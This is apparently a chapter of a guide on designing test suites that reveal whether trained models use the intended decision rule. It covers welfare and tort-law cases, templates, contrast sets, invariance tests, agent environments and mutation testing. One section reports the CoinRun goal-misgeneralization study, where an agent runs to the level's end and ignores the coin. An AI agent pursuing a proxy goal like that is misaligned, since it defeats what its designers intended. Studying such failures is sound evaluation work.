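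Boundary cases show that a cut-off is wrong, but not by how much. When Bench-Capon retrained his networks on single-failure data, they switched to "entitled" at about age 45 for women and 50 for men, according to Steging and colleagues. Testing a woman of 59 and a man of 64 would have exposed both errors, but cut-offs of 58 and 63, which would do much less harm, could have produced the same wrong answers. The tester therefore needs cases spread over the whole range as well as cases near the boundary.

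### Conditions that share a feature

No feature of the welfare benefit appears in more than one condition, so the tester can hold five conditions fixed while varying the sixth. In Dutch tort law, by contrast, the violation of a statutory duty is part of both the unlawfulness condition and the purpose condition.

Suppose someone's act caused damage, was their fault and had no justification, but violated no right and broke no rule of proper social conduct. The relevant statute protects against a different kind of damage. If the tester changes "violated a statutory duty" from no to yes, the act becomes unlawful, but the change also makes the purpose condition fail. The correct answer is "no duty to pay" in both cases, so the pair tests neither condition, even though only one feature changed.

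The tester can avoid this by choosing the surrounding facts with both conditions in mind. To test unlawfulness, the tester chooses a statute that protects against this kind of damage, and the same change then turns "no" into "yes". To test purpose, the tester makes the act unlawful for a separate reason, such as an unjustified violation of a right, and the change turns "yes" into "no". Hayhurst and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aircraft software when a condition appears twice in a decision. An engineer can't change one occurrence without changing the other, so they work through the logic of the whole decision to see which condition produced the result.

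Steging and colleagues built dedicated test sets for two of the five tort-law conditions. The larger set has 168 cases and varies the features that determine unlawfulness: the three kinds of unlawful act and the justification. The smaller has 128 cases and varies the three grounds for holding someone answerable: fault, the law and common opinion. These grounds allow eight combinations, and 16 combinations of the remaining features satisfy both unlawfulness and purpose, which gives 8 × 16 = 128 cases. The swapped names in the papers' text therefore did not affect this set either.

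The same counting gives the sizes of the three sets that they did not build.

| Condition tested | Cases with a duty to pay | Cases without one | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 112 | 112 | 224 |
| Damage | 112 | 112 | 224 |
| Unlawfulness | 112 | 56 | 168 |
| Purpose | 112 | 42 | 154 |
| Imputability (fault, law or common opinion) | 112 | 16 | 128 |

Every set contains the same 112 cases with a duty to pay, because such a case has to meet all five conditions. Only the cases without a duty to pay differ from set to set, and they are the main test of whether a model uses the condition in question. The imputability set has only 16 of them, so a model that always finds a duty to pay is right on 87.5% of that set. A tester can correct the imbalance by repeating those 16 cases or by using fewer of the 112.

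With only 1,024 possible cases, the tester could also run all of them. Steging and colleagues point out that anyone who has every case and its answer could use a lookup table instead of a neural network, although a tester may still need to check a network someone else trained. But running every case doesn't replace the dedicated sets, because a rule that ignores imputability is wrong on only 16 of the 1,024 cases and so scores 98.4% overall. The tester can see the omission only by grouping the cases by condition.

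### When there are too many cases to run

The welfare benefit has far too many possible cases to test them all. Its 12 relevant features alone allow about 5.2 × 10^10 different claimants, which would take more than 1,600 years to run at one case a second. A small network that processed a million cases a second would finish in about 15 hours, but the 52 irrelevant features, each with 101 possible values, raise the number of distinct inputs to roughly 10^115.

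Testers reduce such numbers by dividing each feature's range into equivalence classes, groups of values that the intended rule treats alike. Age has three classes (under 60, 60 to 64, and 65 or over), and capital and distance have two each. Combining these with the yes/no features, including all 32 contribution records, gives 6,144 classes of claimant. Testing one case from each is practical for most models.

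This approach can miss errors because the classes come from the intended rule, and the model may divide the range elsewhere. If the model required women to be at least 70, testing the "65 or over" class with a woman of 80 would not reveal the error. Drawing several random values from each class reduces this risk, as does adding values based on the list of rival rules.

A covering array reduces the number further. It is a set of cases in which every combination of values for any two features appears at least once, though the tester can choose to cover combinations of three or more. The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an array that covers every three-way combination of ten yes/no features in 13 cases, compared with 1,024 for a complete list. For *n* features with *v* values each, the number of cases needed to cover all *t*-way combinations grows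 in proportion to *v*^*t* log *n*, so it rises slowly with *n* but steeply with *t*.

A 13-case array applied directly to the tort-law features would have the same flaw as mixed-failure data. About one in nine possible cases has a duty to pay, so the array would typically include one or two such cases. Most of the others would fail several conditions at once, since only 338 of the 912 cases without a duty to pay fail exactly one.

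Covering arrays are more useful for varying the background of isolated cases. For example, the tester could combine the eight age-and-sex cases from the earlier table with the six contribution records that pass, the two combinations of patient type and distance that pass, and two levels of capital, one low and one near the limit. There are 192 possible combinations, but 48 cases are enough for every pair of values to appear together, and the age condition still decides the answer in all 48.

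Records of software failures support testing small combinations. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, one or two values triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. No failure in the systems they reviewed needed more than six. NIST recommends the same approach for autonomous vehicles and cites a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car.

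It isn't clear that this pattern holds for trained models, which can combine weak signals from many features at once. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the picture, for example with blur, and made small spelling or spacing errors in the question, neither of which should change the answer. Each question had 40 versions with one change and 400 with a change to both picture and question. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, passed all 40 single-change tests on several hundred questions but failed at least one combination on 26–29% of those questions.

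Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations for each question. Covering arrays for pairs of settings found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models. Starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often made other models fail found about 80%. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and the tests used changes that should not affect the answer rather than conditions that should decide it. Still, when the number of tests is limited, the result supports testing suspected rival rules and the errors of earlier models before covering combinations evenly.

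Testers can also count the combinations in existing data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the share of valid combinations that appear in a data set. Calculating this share over conditions instead of raw features would show whether the training data include anyone who fails only the age condition. Low coverage helps the tester decide where to look first, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores age.

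### Isolated cases and realistic cases

Cases that isolate one condition are deliberately unrepresentative, and some testers object to that. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that one wrong answer doesn't show that an AI system is defective, because testers can always find counterexamples. On this view, a test needs many cases, chosen in proportion to how often they occur in use, and combinatorial testing that ignores those frequencies gives invalid results.

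Sampling cases in proportion to their frequency suits estimating an error rate. A model that scores 70% on the age set may not decide 70% of real claims correctly. But proportional sampling hides a missing condition when the cases that would reveal it are rare. If every feature were drawn at random from the value ranges in the welfare experiments, a tester would need about 5,700 claimants to find one man aged 60 to 64 who met the other five conditions. A benefits office may want to know how the model treats that man even if such cases are rare, because he has a right to a decision under the rule.

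The objection is stronger when isolating a condition produces applicants who could not exist. A five-year-old with a spouse in hospital and four years of contributions isolates the age condition, but a model trained on real claims would never have seen a similar case, and a wrong answer would harm no one. A 62-year-old man with a full contribution record tests the same condition and could apply in real life.

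When several cases would expose the same rival rule, the tester should choose the one most likely to occur. Cases near a cut-off are usually among the more likely, particularly if Bench-Capon was right that people tend to claim when they have some chance of success. The tester can also take the background facts from real claimants who qualified, instead of drawing them at random, and change only the features of the chosen condition. This preserves ordinary links between features, such as any tendency for older claimants to have more capital.

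Impossible claimants are still useful in a response curve, where very low ages help show whether the output changes with age at all. The scored set should exclude them, because a developer could reasonably dismiss a failure on a married five-year-old, and the score would mix errors that affect real claimants with errors that don't.

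## Building the cases in text, images and interactive tasks

A tester can change one fact in a table of claimants without changing the others, but can rarely do so in text. Suppose the 84-year-old claimant from the seven cases above applies by letter and mentions that she retired twenty years ago. If the tester changes her age to 40, she appears to have retired at 20, and a model might reject her because the letter makes no sense rather than because she is too young. If the tester changes "my husband" to "my brother" but overlooks a remark about their wedding, it is unclear whether she meets the spouse condition.

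An edit to a text or a picture can therefore change a second condition by accident, and someone has to work out the correct answer again. Most of the methods below make that relabelling easy or unnecessary.

### Templates filled from word lists

A template is a sentence with gaps and a list of words for each gap. To test negation, Ribeiro and colleagues used the template "I *negation* *positive verb* the *thing*". The first gap takes phrases such as "didn't" and "can't say I", the second takes "love" or "like", and the third takes "food", "flight" or "service". A program writes out every combination, so three lists of ten words give 1,000 sentences. Each sentence expresses a negative opinion, so the tester has to label only the template.

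The CheckList software also suggests words for the gaps, using a language model trained to fill in missing words. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which a person sorts into positive and negative lists. In the two-hour experiment described earlier, people with this tool produced an average of 198 cases per test, compared with five to seven for those without it. Those without it often tested the right idea, such as negation, but with too little variety to find the bug.

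In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's service misclassified 54.2% of simple negated sentences like "The food is not poor", and Amazon's misclassified 29.4%. When the negation came at the end of the sentence, all three services were wrong at least 90% of the time.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to test for three rival rules in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. They suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. Their test set, HANS, has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. For each rule, five templates produce pairs on which the rule gives the right answer, and five produce pairs on which it gives the wrong one.

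| Rival rule: answer "yes" if the second sentence … | A pair where the rule is right | A pair where the rule is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." "The lawyer visited the doctors." | 95% | 16% |
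| is an unbroken run of words from the first | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." "The lawyer danced." | 99% | 4% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the first | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted." "The judges shouted." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." "The actor slept." | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test set. Three other models, all weaker than BERT on that set, mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the rival rules fail. Guessing would give 50%, so scores this low are much better evidence that a model follows a rival rule than scores near 50%, which a model could get without following any consistent rule.

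McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, since a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the grammar. Where a template depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction. They also counted the training pairs that supported or contradicted the rules. Of the pairs in which the second sentence reused only words from the first, 2,158 supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them by learning a separate rule about "not".

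People found HANS harder than ordinary test pairs, but they made different mistakes from the models. Paid online workers got 76% right, with similar accuracy on "yes" pairs (75%) and "no" pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

Training on templated pairs may teach a model a new rival rule. McCoy and colleagues retrained the models after adding 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. They then repeated the training without the pairs in which a passive first sentence guarantees that the second is true, but kept the passive pairs where the answer is "no". BERT's accuracy on the missing kind fell from 100% to zero, probably because it had learned from the templates to answer "no" to every passive sentence.

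### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Template sentences are short and alike, so to test a model on natural material, testers edit real cases. A minimal pair is two cases that differ in only one respect, chosen so that the correct answer changes. For example, a model might have to identify which of two events came first. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", replacing only "once" with "before" reverses the order of events.

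That pair comes from Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They asked researchers who knew a dataset well, usually its creators, to take cases from its test set and make small edits that would normally change the answer. The edited versions of one case form a contrast set. The researchers did this for ten datasets, making up to about 1,000 edited cases for each. Most edited cases took one to three minutes to write and label, so 1,000 took 17 to 50 hours. Sentences that needed a full grammatical analysis took 15 minutes each.

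The table gives the results for five of the datasets. Consistency is the percentage of contrast sets in which the model got every case right, including the original.

| Task | Score on original cases | Score on edited cases | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Statements about two pictures | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
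| Questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row covers pairs of sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks in the first sentence and the demanding in the second. The program analysed both sentences correctly in only 17.3% of the pairs. Its analysis seems to have depended on the words "demanded talks with" and not on what came next. A large ordinary test set would probably not reveal this, because it would seldom contain the same three words with both meanings.

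Some contrast sets don't isolate a condition. In one film review, the editor changed "promising" to "perfect", "copious" to "hilarious" and "fails miserably" to "creates a deep connection", among other things. The new review is clearly positive, but a model that only counted positive words would also distinguish it from the original. The edit about Colonel Collins isolates the condition much better because it changes only one word.

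Pictures are harder to edit than sentences. The picture task gives a model two photographs and a statement, such as "The left photograph contains twice as many dogs as the right." The editors could change "twice" to "three times", which affects only the number. They could also replace a photograph with a similar one from the web that shows a different number of dogs, but its background, lighting and breed would differ too. Testers should therefore edit the sentence when they can, and use several replacement photographs when the picture has to change.

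Edited cases may also be harder or less clear than the originals, which would lower any model's score. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by having team members answer cases that others had written. On film reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points, while the model's fell by 9.6. On Quoref, which tests working out whom a text refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so almost half of the model's drop there may be due to harder or noisier cases.

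Gardner and colleagues advise editors not to look at a model's answers while they work, because the cases would then reflect that model's quirks. They accept trying a few edits on a model first, to learn which kinds are worth the effort. A tester can therefore still use the errors of earlier models to find rival rules to test, and then write the cases without consulting any model.

### Tests that need no labels

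Some tests avoid the labelling problem by comparing a model's answers before and after the tester changes a case. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the answer. In a directional test, the change should move the answer one way, or at least not the other way. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to the original case, so both tests work on real cases that no expert has labelled. For the welfare benefit, changing a claimant's name should not change the decision, and giving her another £1,000 should never turn a rejection into an award.

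Ribeiro and colleagues applied both kinds of test to unlabelled tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed the sentiment predicted by Google's service on 20.8% of the tweets, and adding a random web address or user name changed the sentiment predicted by Amazon's on 24.8%. They counted a change only if the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1. In a directional test, they added insults such as "You are lame." to the tweets, and Google's service rated 34.6% of the tweets as more positive than before.

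Swapping details can also reveal a bias that an average score would hide. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was the doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man.

A model that ignores its input passes every invariance test, and a model that accepts every claimant also passes the directional test about capital. These tests therefore work best alongside cases where the answer has to change.

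The tester must also be right that the edit leaves the answer alone. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 chat messages and 50 yes/no questions. Pass rates ranged from 60% to 98%, depending on the task, the edit and the prompt, and negation produced the lowest. But some of the failures may be faults in the edits:

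- Both versions of a question asked whether it would be impossible to seat every US Chief Justice on a Boeing 737, but one specified "female" Chief Justices. GPT-4o changed its answer. No woman has held the office, so the edited question is about an empty group and has no obvious answer.
- "The traffic is heavy" became "She thinks the traffic is heavy", and the verdict changed from negative to neutral. Racharak and colleagues suggest gender stereotyping, but the edit also turned a complaint into a report of someone else's opinion. Comparing "She thinks" with "He thinks" would have isolated gender.

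Other failures are harder to excuse, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash reversing its answer to a question about army recruits with multiple sclerosis when two letters in "sclerosis" were swapped.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and few published results of this kind cover the leading models of late 2026. The pass rates show what such tests can find, but they are weak evidence of how often today's best models would fail. Given Wan and Wang's results, testers of newer models should at least include combinations of harmless changes.

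### Generating text from a formal structure

A tester can also begin with a formal structure whose answer is certain and turn it into text. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) does this with puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. In the simplest puzzle, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and the model must decide whether to believe that the train is late. The answer is no, because nobody has challenged Bob. If Charlie then says Bob is lying, Bob's accusation fails and the answer becomes yes.

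The generator first builds a graph, in which each point is a witness's testimony and each arrow is an accusation. It calculates the answer from the graph, then fills in names and a statement from lists of 474 names and 90 everyday statements. There are two kinds of graph:

- In a single chain, each witness accuses the one before. The first witness is believable if the number of witnesses is odd. Steging and colleagues generated 100 puzzles for each length from 1 to 25, or 2,500 in all.
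- In a branching graph, several chains of accusers lead to the first witness, who is believable only if every chain has an even number of accusers. There are 508 such graphs with up to 15 witnesses, and five puzzles for each gave 2,540.

A model could solve all the single chains by counting the witnesses and checking whether the number is odd, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes found this pattern. The branching graphs expose this rival rule because it can fail on them. If Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, for example, there are three witnesses, but the answer is still no.

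On the single chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 77.3% right and GPT-4o 72.3%, while o1-preview solved all 75 it was given. Most models did better when the correct answer was yes. They tended to treat the first witness as truthful and reject the accusers' claims for lack of supporting evidence, although the instructions didn't require any.

On the branching graphs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 86.8% and GPT-4o 51.8%. But the correct answer was "no" in about 91% of these puzzles, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than both models. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o accepted 95% of the statements it should have accepted, but also 52% of those it should have rejected. When Steging and colleagues shuffled the order of the testimonies, these figures fell to 76% and 25%. The order doesn't affect the correct answer, so this was also an invariance test. GPT-4o failed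 it, even though its overall accuracy rose to 75.4%.

o1-preview attempted only 262 branching puzzles, all of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had got wrong. It solved 91.6%, and all 22 of its errors were on statements it should have rejected. Newer models have superseded all those in the study, but the generator can produce puzzles with longer chains and more branches, so testers can repeat the experiment on current models with harder, unpublished puzzles.

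The graph makes the answer certain, but the English version is ambiguous. According to the instructions, "Witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying". Read literally, this means rejecting Alice as soon as Bob accuses her, even if Charlie then discredits Bob. A model that followed the literal wording would lose marks on every chain with an odd number of witnesses greater than one. Adding a sentence to say that accusations from discredited witnesses don't count would remove the ambiguity.

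The same method works for the welfare benefit. A program can turn each row of the seven cases, or of the larger sets built from them, into a letter. The label comes from the row, so the tester only has to check that the wording conveys each fact clearly.

### Cases written by language models

Language models can write varied cases in minutes, but they make mistakes in the answers. It is safest to have the model propose the input and to get the correct answer from another source. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), which tests how well models write software specifications, several language models proposed inputs for programming problems. An online judge, the program that checks entries to a programming site, then accepted or rejected each input until every problem had 50 valid and 50 invalid ones.

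*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a second filter. After a correct program supplies the answers, the researchers discard any case that known faulty programs also get right, since it can't distinguish them from the correct one. In their worked example, this removed two cases and left 248. Some bad cases still got through. One kind described a shape without any check that its side lengths were possible, which led the researchers to mark correct answers as wrong.

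When no program can supply the answer, people must review the cases. The share they reject or rewrite varies too much for a single rate to be useful. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), reviewers could accept, edit or reject each case that GPT-4o had written. They saw no need to edit the cases for three text benchmarks. For records of agents at work, they edited 2 of the 16 that GPT-4o had tried to improve and 14 of the 16 that it had tried to make worse. The researchers attribute this mainly to GPT-4o's safety training, which interfered when it was asked to write bad behaviour. A test suite for harmful conduct may therefore need more human editing than one for a harmless subject such as pensions.

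Some projects use other language models as reviewers. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, first loads each scenario in the software that will run it. One panel of language models then checks that the scenario is valid, another checks that it is realistic and worth running, and people inspect a sample. This catches broken scenarios with little human effort, but agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on turning legislation into rules that a computer can apply, acknowledges that its own quality scores, which come from a language model, measure only internal consistency. The project relies on cases with expert-written outcomes to check correctness, including "corner cases" in which one exception overrides another.

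Machine-written cases also tend to resemble each other. *From What to How* (2026) examined software tests written by a mid-sized DeepSeek model and found many near-duplicates. In a system where a booking could be confirmed, cancelled or pending, the model repeatedly tested confirmed and cancelled bookings but left out pending ones. In *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), people rated tests for 52 software features without knowing who had written them. Human-written tests averaged 4.04 for completeness, GPT-4o's 3.91 and Llama 3.1's 3.61. The gap for GPT-4o is small, and newer models have probably narrowed it, but in a targeted test suite, an overlooked state matters more than a slightly lower average suggests. For example, a model asked to write cases about welfare claimants might include plenty of people aged 30 or 80 but no men aged 62.

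Writers' habits can also reveal the answer. Gardner and colleagues cite earlier work on a large inference dataset written by paid workers. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in its pairs where the first sentence guaranteed the second. A language model that writes all the cases could introduce similar patterns, for instance by making every ineligible claimant sound apologetic. Having the model write one letter and then changing only the deciding fact keeps the style the same for both answers.

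### Rearranged environments for agents

An agent takes a series of actions instead of giving one answer, so a test case is a situation to act in. The equivalent of a minimal pair is two environments that differ only in the position of one object. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. They rewarded an agent only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

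They then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They therefore recorded dying or getting stuck, which shows a lack of skill, separately from reaching the end without the coin, which shows skilled play in pursuit of the wrong goal.

The percentage of coins collected can be misleading here, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible to the agent. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how large the effect can be. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is little evidence that it was trying to get the coin. A better test level would put the coin off the route to the right, so that only an agent looking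 for it would find it.

Moving the coin rules out the intended goal but doesn't show which goal the agent learned instead. It might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall that always stood next to the coin. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, but this one went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

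In one maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and was then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not distinguished between seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on which the designers wanted.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

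Invariance tests also work on some agents. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapted CheckList to an agent that plays a strategy game on a map with two identical lanes. Swapping the contents of the two lanes should not change the agent's estimated chance of winning. Users could also search for predictions that break the game's rules, such as a damaged base regaining health. But these checks use the agent's forecasts, so they require access to its planning process, and people must be able to understand that process.

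### Why agents' tasks resist division into classes

Dividing age into three classes worked for the welfare benefit because the tester chose every input and could tell which differences mattered. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these assumptions hold less well for agents built on language models.

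Actions that look alike can have very different consequences. In one scenario, an agent proposes two changes to the positions of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while the other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who classifies actions by type would call both "reassigning a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

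The agent also chooses some of its own inputs. Suppose a welfare agent looks up claimants' records before deciding their claims. The tester changes a claimant's age, and the agent checks her pension record instead of her bank balance. The two runs differ in both her age and the records the agent read, so the tester can't attribute a different decision to age alone. Stored memory causes a similar problem, because an agent that retains information from earlier claims may treat an identical one differently.

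Richard and colleagues therefore test the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps from request to result. The steps can reveal a fault even when the final answer is correct. If the welfare agent reaches a correct decision without looking up the claimant's capital, and had no other source for the amount, its decision can't have depended on the resources condition. The tester can specify classes of acceptable trajectories, such as those in which the agent checks capital before it awards the benefit.

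The tester can recover some control by giving the agent a simulated records system with fixed contents and clearing its memory before each run. Repeating each case several times also helps, since a small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. But the results then apply only to an agent that starts with no memory. In one of the military scenarios, the agent's job is to carry information from one shift to the next, so clearing its memory would remove the ability its users want.

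## Checking the suite before trusting its results

When a model does badly on a new test suite, the fault may lie in the suite. A good score can be just as misleading. The tester should check for four kinds of mistake before relying on any result:

- A label is wrong. If the tester labels the welfare cases with the printed formula, which requires capital below £3,000, a model that correctly accepts someone with exactly £3,000 loses a mark.
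- A case breaks a second condition by accident. Suppose a letter from a claimant of 40 also places her 80 miles from a husband who is an in-patient. A model that ignores age can reject her because of the distance and still get the mark.
- Some regularity gives the answer away. If every claimant below pensionable age writes in a chatty style, a model can use the style and ignore the age.
- The format is odd. A model that decides ordinary claims correctly may fail on a letter that gives the claimant's age in Roman numerals.

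Wrong labels and odd formats make sound models fail, while accidental second failures and regularities let unsound models pass.

### Running models whose rule is known

The most direct check is to run the suite on reference models, whose rules the tester already knows. For the welfare benefit, a reference model can be a few lines of code. An especially useful one applies four of the conditions perfectly and ignores age and distance, the two that Bench-Capon's networks missed. The tester can work out its score on every test set in advance.

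The program's scores on mixed-failure and single-failure data follow from the earlier count. Under the value ranges that Steging and colleagues list, a claimant designed to fail on age or distance in the mixed-failure data has a chance of 0.1875 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 1.4%, of meeting the four conditions that the program checks. The program therefore wrongly accepts between five and six of the 400 such claimants on average, and scores 99.77%. On single-failure data it wrongly accepts all 400 and scores 83.3%.

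In the dedicated age and distance test sets, every claimant meets the four conditions the program checks, so the program accepts them all. Its score is therefore the share of claimants who are eligible, which is 42.5% on the age set and 50% on the distance set.

The same reasoning gives the scores of other reference models.

| Program | Mixed-failure data | Single-failure data | Age set | Distance set |
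|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores age | 99.94% | 91.7% | 42.5% | 100% |
| Ignores age and distance | 99.77% | 83.3% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Treats 60 as pensionable age for everyone | over 99.99% | about 99.7% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Accepts everyone | 50% | 50% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Rejects everyone | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 50% |

On the age set, a program that rejects everyone scores higher than one that gets five of the six conditions right. The dedicated sets also can't distinguish a program that ignores age and distance from one that accepts everyone, although ordinary accuracy easily does.

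The program with the full rule should score 100% everywhere. If it doesn't, either the program or some of the labels are wrong. This check catches few mistakes if the program and the labels come from the same code, since any mistake would appear in both. Someone who didn't write the labelling code should write the program from the experts' conditions.

Testers can find cases that accidentally fail a second condition by running programs that each omit one condition. For example, a program that ignores distance should score 100% on the age set. If it wrongly accepts a claimant in that set, the claimant must fail the distance condition.

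Simple programs can also reveal regularities. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) found that a program with three simple rules scored over 80% on a set of sentence pairs meant to test numerical reasoning. In 35% of the pairs, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs had the same label. A tester could delete every statement of age from the welfare letters and train a word-counting program on half of the letters. On the other half, that program should do no better than always giving the more common answer.

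### Counting the planted faults that a suite detects

Software engineers use a general version of this check, called mutation testing. They make many copies of a working program, introduce a small fault into each, such as a changed arithmetic operation, and run the tests on these "mutants". A test detects a mutant if the original program passes it and the mutant fails it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one test detects.

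The seven rival rules listed for the benefit can serve as mutants to check the test set of seven welfare claimants from the earlier table. The claimants expose the three rules that ignore age, distance or contributions, and the rule that requires all five contributions, because it rejects the first claimant, who paid four. They miss the rule that uses age 60 for everyone, since all seven claimants are women, as well as the rule with a slightly wrong distance cut-off and the rule that uses an irrelevant feature. The mutation score is 4/7, or 57%, and the tester can use each surviving mutant to work out which cases to add. *DeepMetis* (2021) automates this step for neural networks by generating inputs aimed at the faults that a test set missed.

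Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted the method to neural networks. They planted faults in the training data, such as wrong labels or missing cases, in the training program, such as a deleted layer, or directly in the trained network. One wrong answer is enough to detect a mutant, so a large test set detects nearly all of them and the ordinary score says little. They therefore counted how many of the possible labels had at least one test case that exposed the mutant:

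mutation score = (total number of exposed labels, summed over mutants) / (number of mutants × number of labels)

They also discarded mutants that made too many errors, since almost any test would expose them. Their score works better for general faults than for missing conditions. A welfare model that ignores age makes mistakes only on claimants who should be labelled "not entitled", so even a perfect suite could expose it on only one of the two labels. Someone testing for missing conditions learns more from a list of the omissions that each dedicated test set detects.

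A planted fault may also have no effect on a trained model. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) trained each faulty model and a clean counterpart five times, using the same random starting points for both, and kept a fault only if a statistical test found a consistent change in the expected direction. With five pairs and a 5% threshold, a fault can pass this test only if all five pairs change in that direction.

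The closest match to a targeted suite is *TestSuiteBench*, in which Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) planted faults that each break one written requirement. They built an average of 74 faulty versions of each of 165 open-source applications, and refined them until 73% failed exactly one test in the reference suite. They then gave AI coding agents only the written specification and asked for a complete test suite. They removed any test that the correct program failed, because a test that every program fails would count as detecting every fault.

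| Agent's model | Tests that the correct program passes | Planted faults detected | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

The last column comes from a separate task in which the agents wrote the application itself from the same specification. They evidently understood most of the requirements, but their tests still missed about half the faults or more. Access to the correct program didn't help. Many suites were too small or left out necessary combinations of inputs, so a suite can be weak even when all its cases are correctly labelled. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and the faulty version ignored the second. Sol's test used only one path and missed the fault, while Opus's used two and caught it.

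*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) acknowledges two limits of mutation scores: some mutants behave exactly like the original, and mutants are not independent of each other. For example, if capital comes in whole pounds, changing "no more than £3,000" to "less than £3,001" has no effect, so no test could detect it. Any claimant who exposes a model with a pensionable age of 30 also exposes one that ignores age, so counting both can inflate the score.

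A suite will also look better than it is if the tester measures it only on the faults used to design it. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) selected tests using one pool of faulty programs and measured them on another pool with different types of fault. For the welfare benefit, the tester could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the cases to write a second batch of faulty programs.

### Expected behaviour that nobody tested

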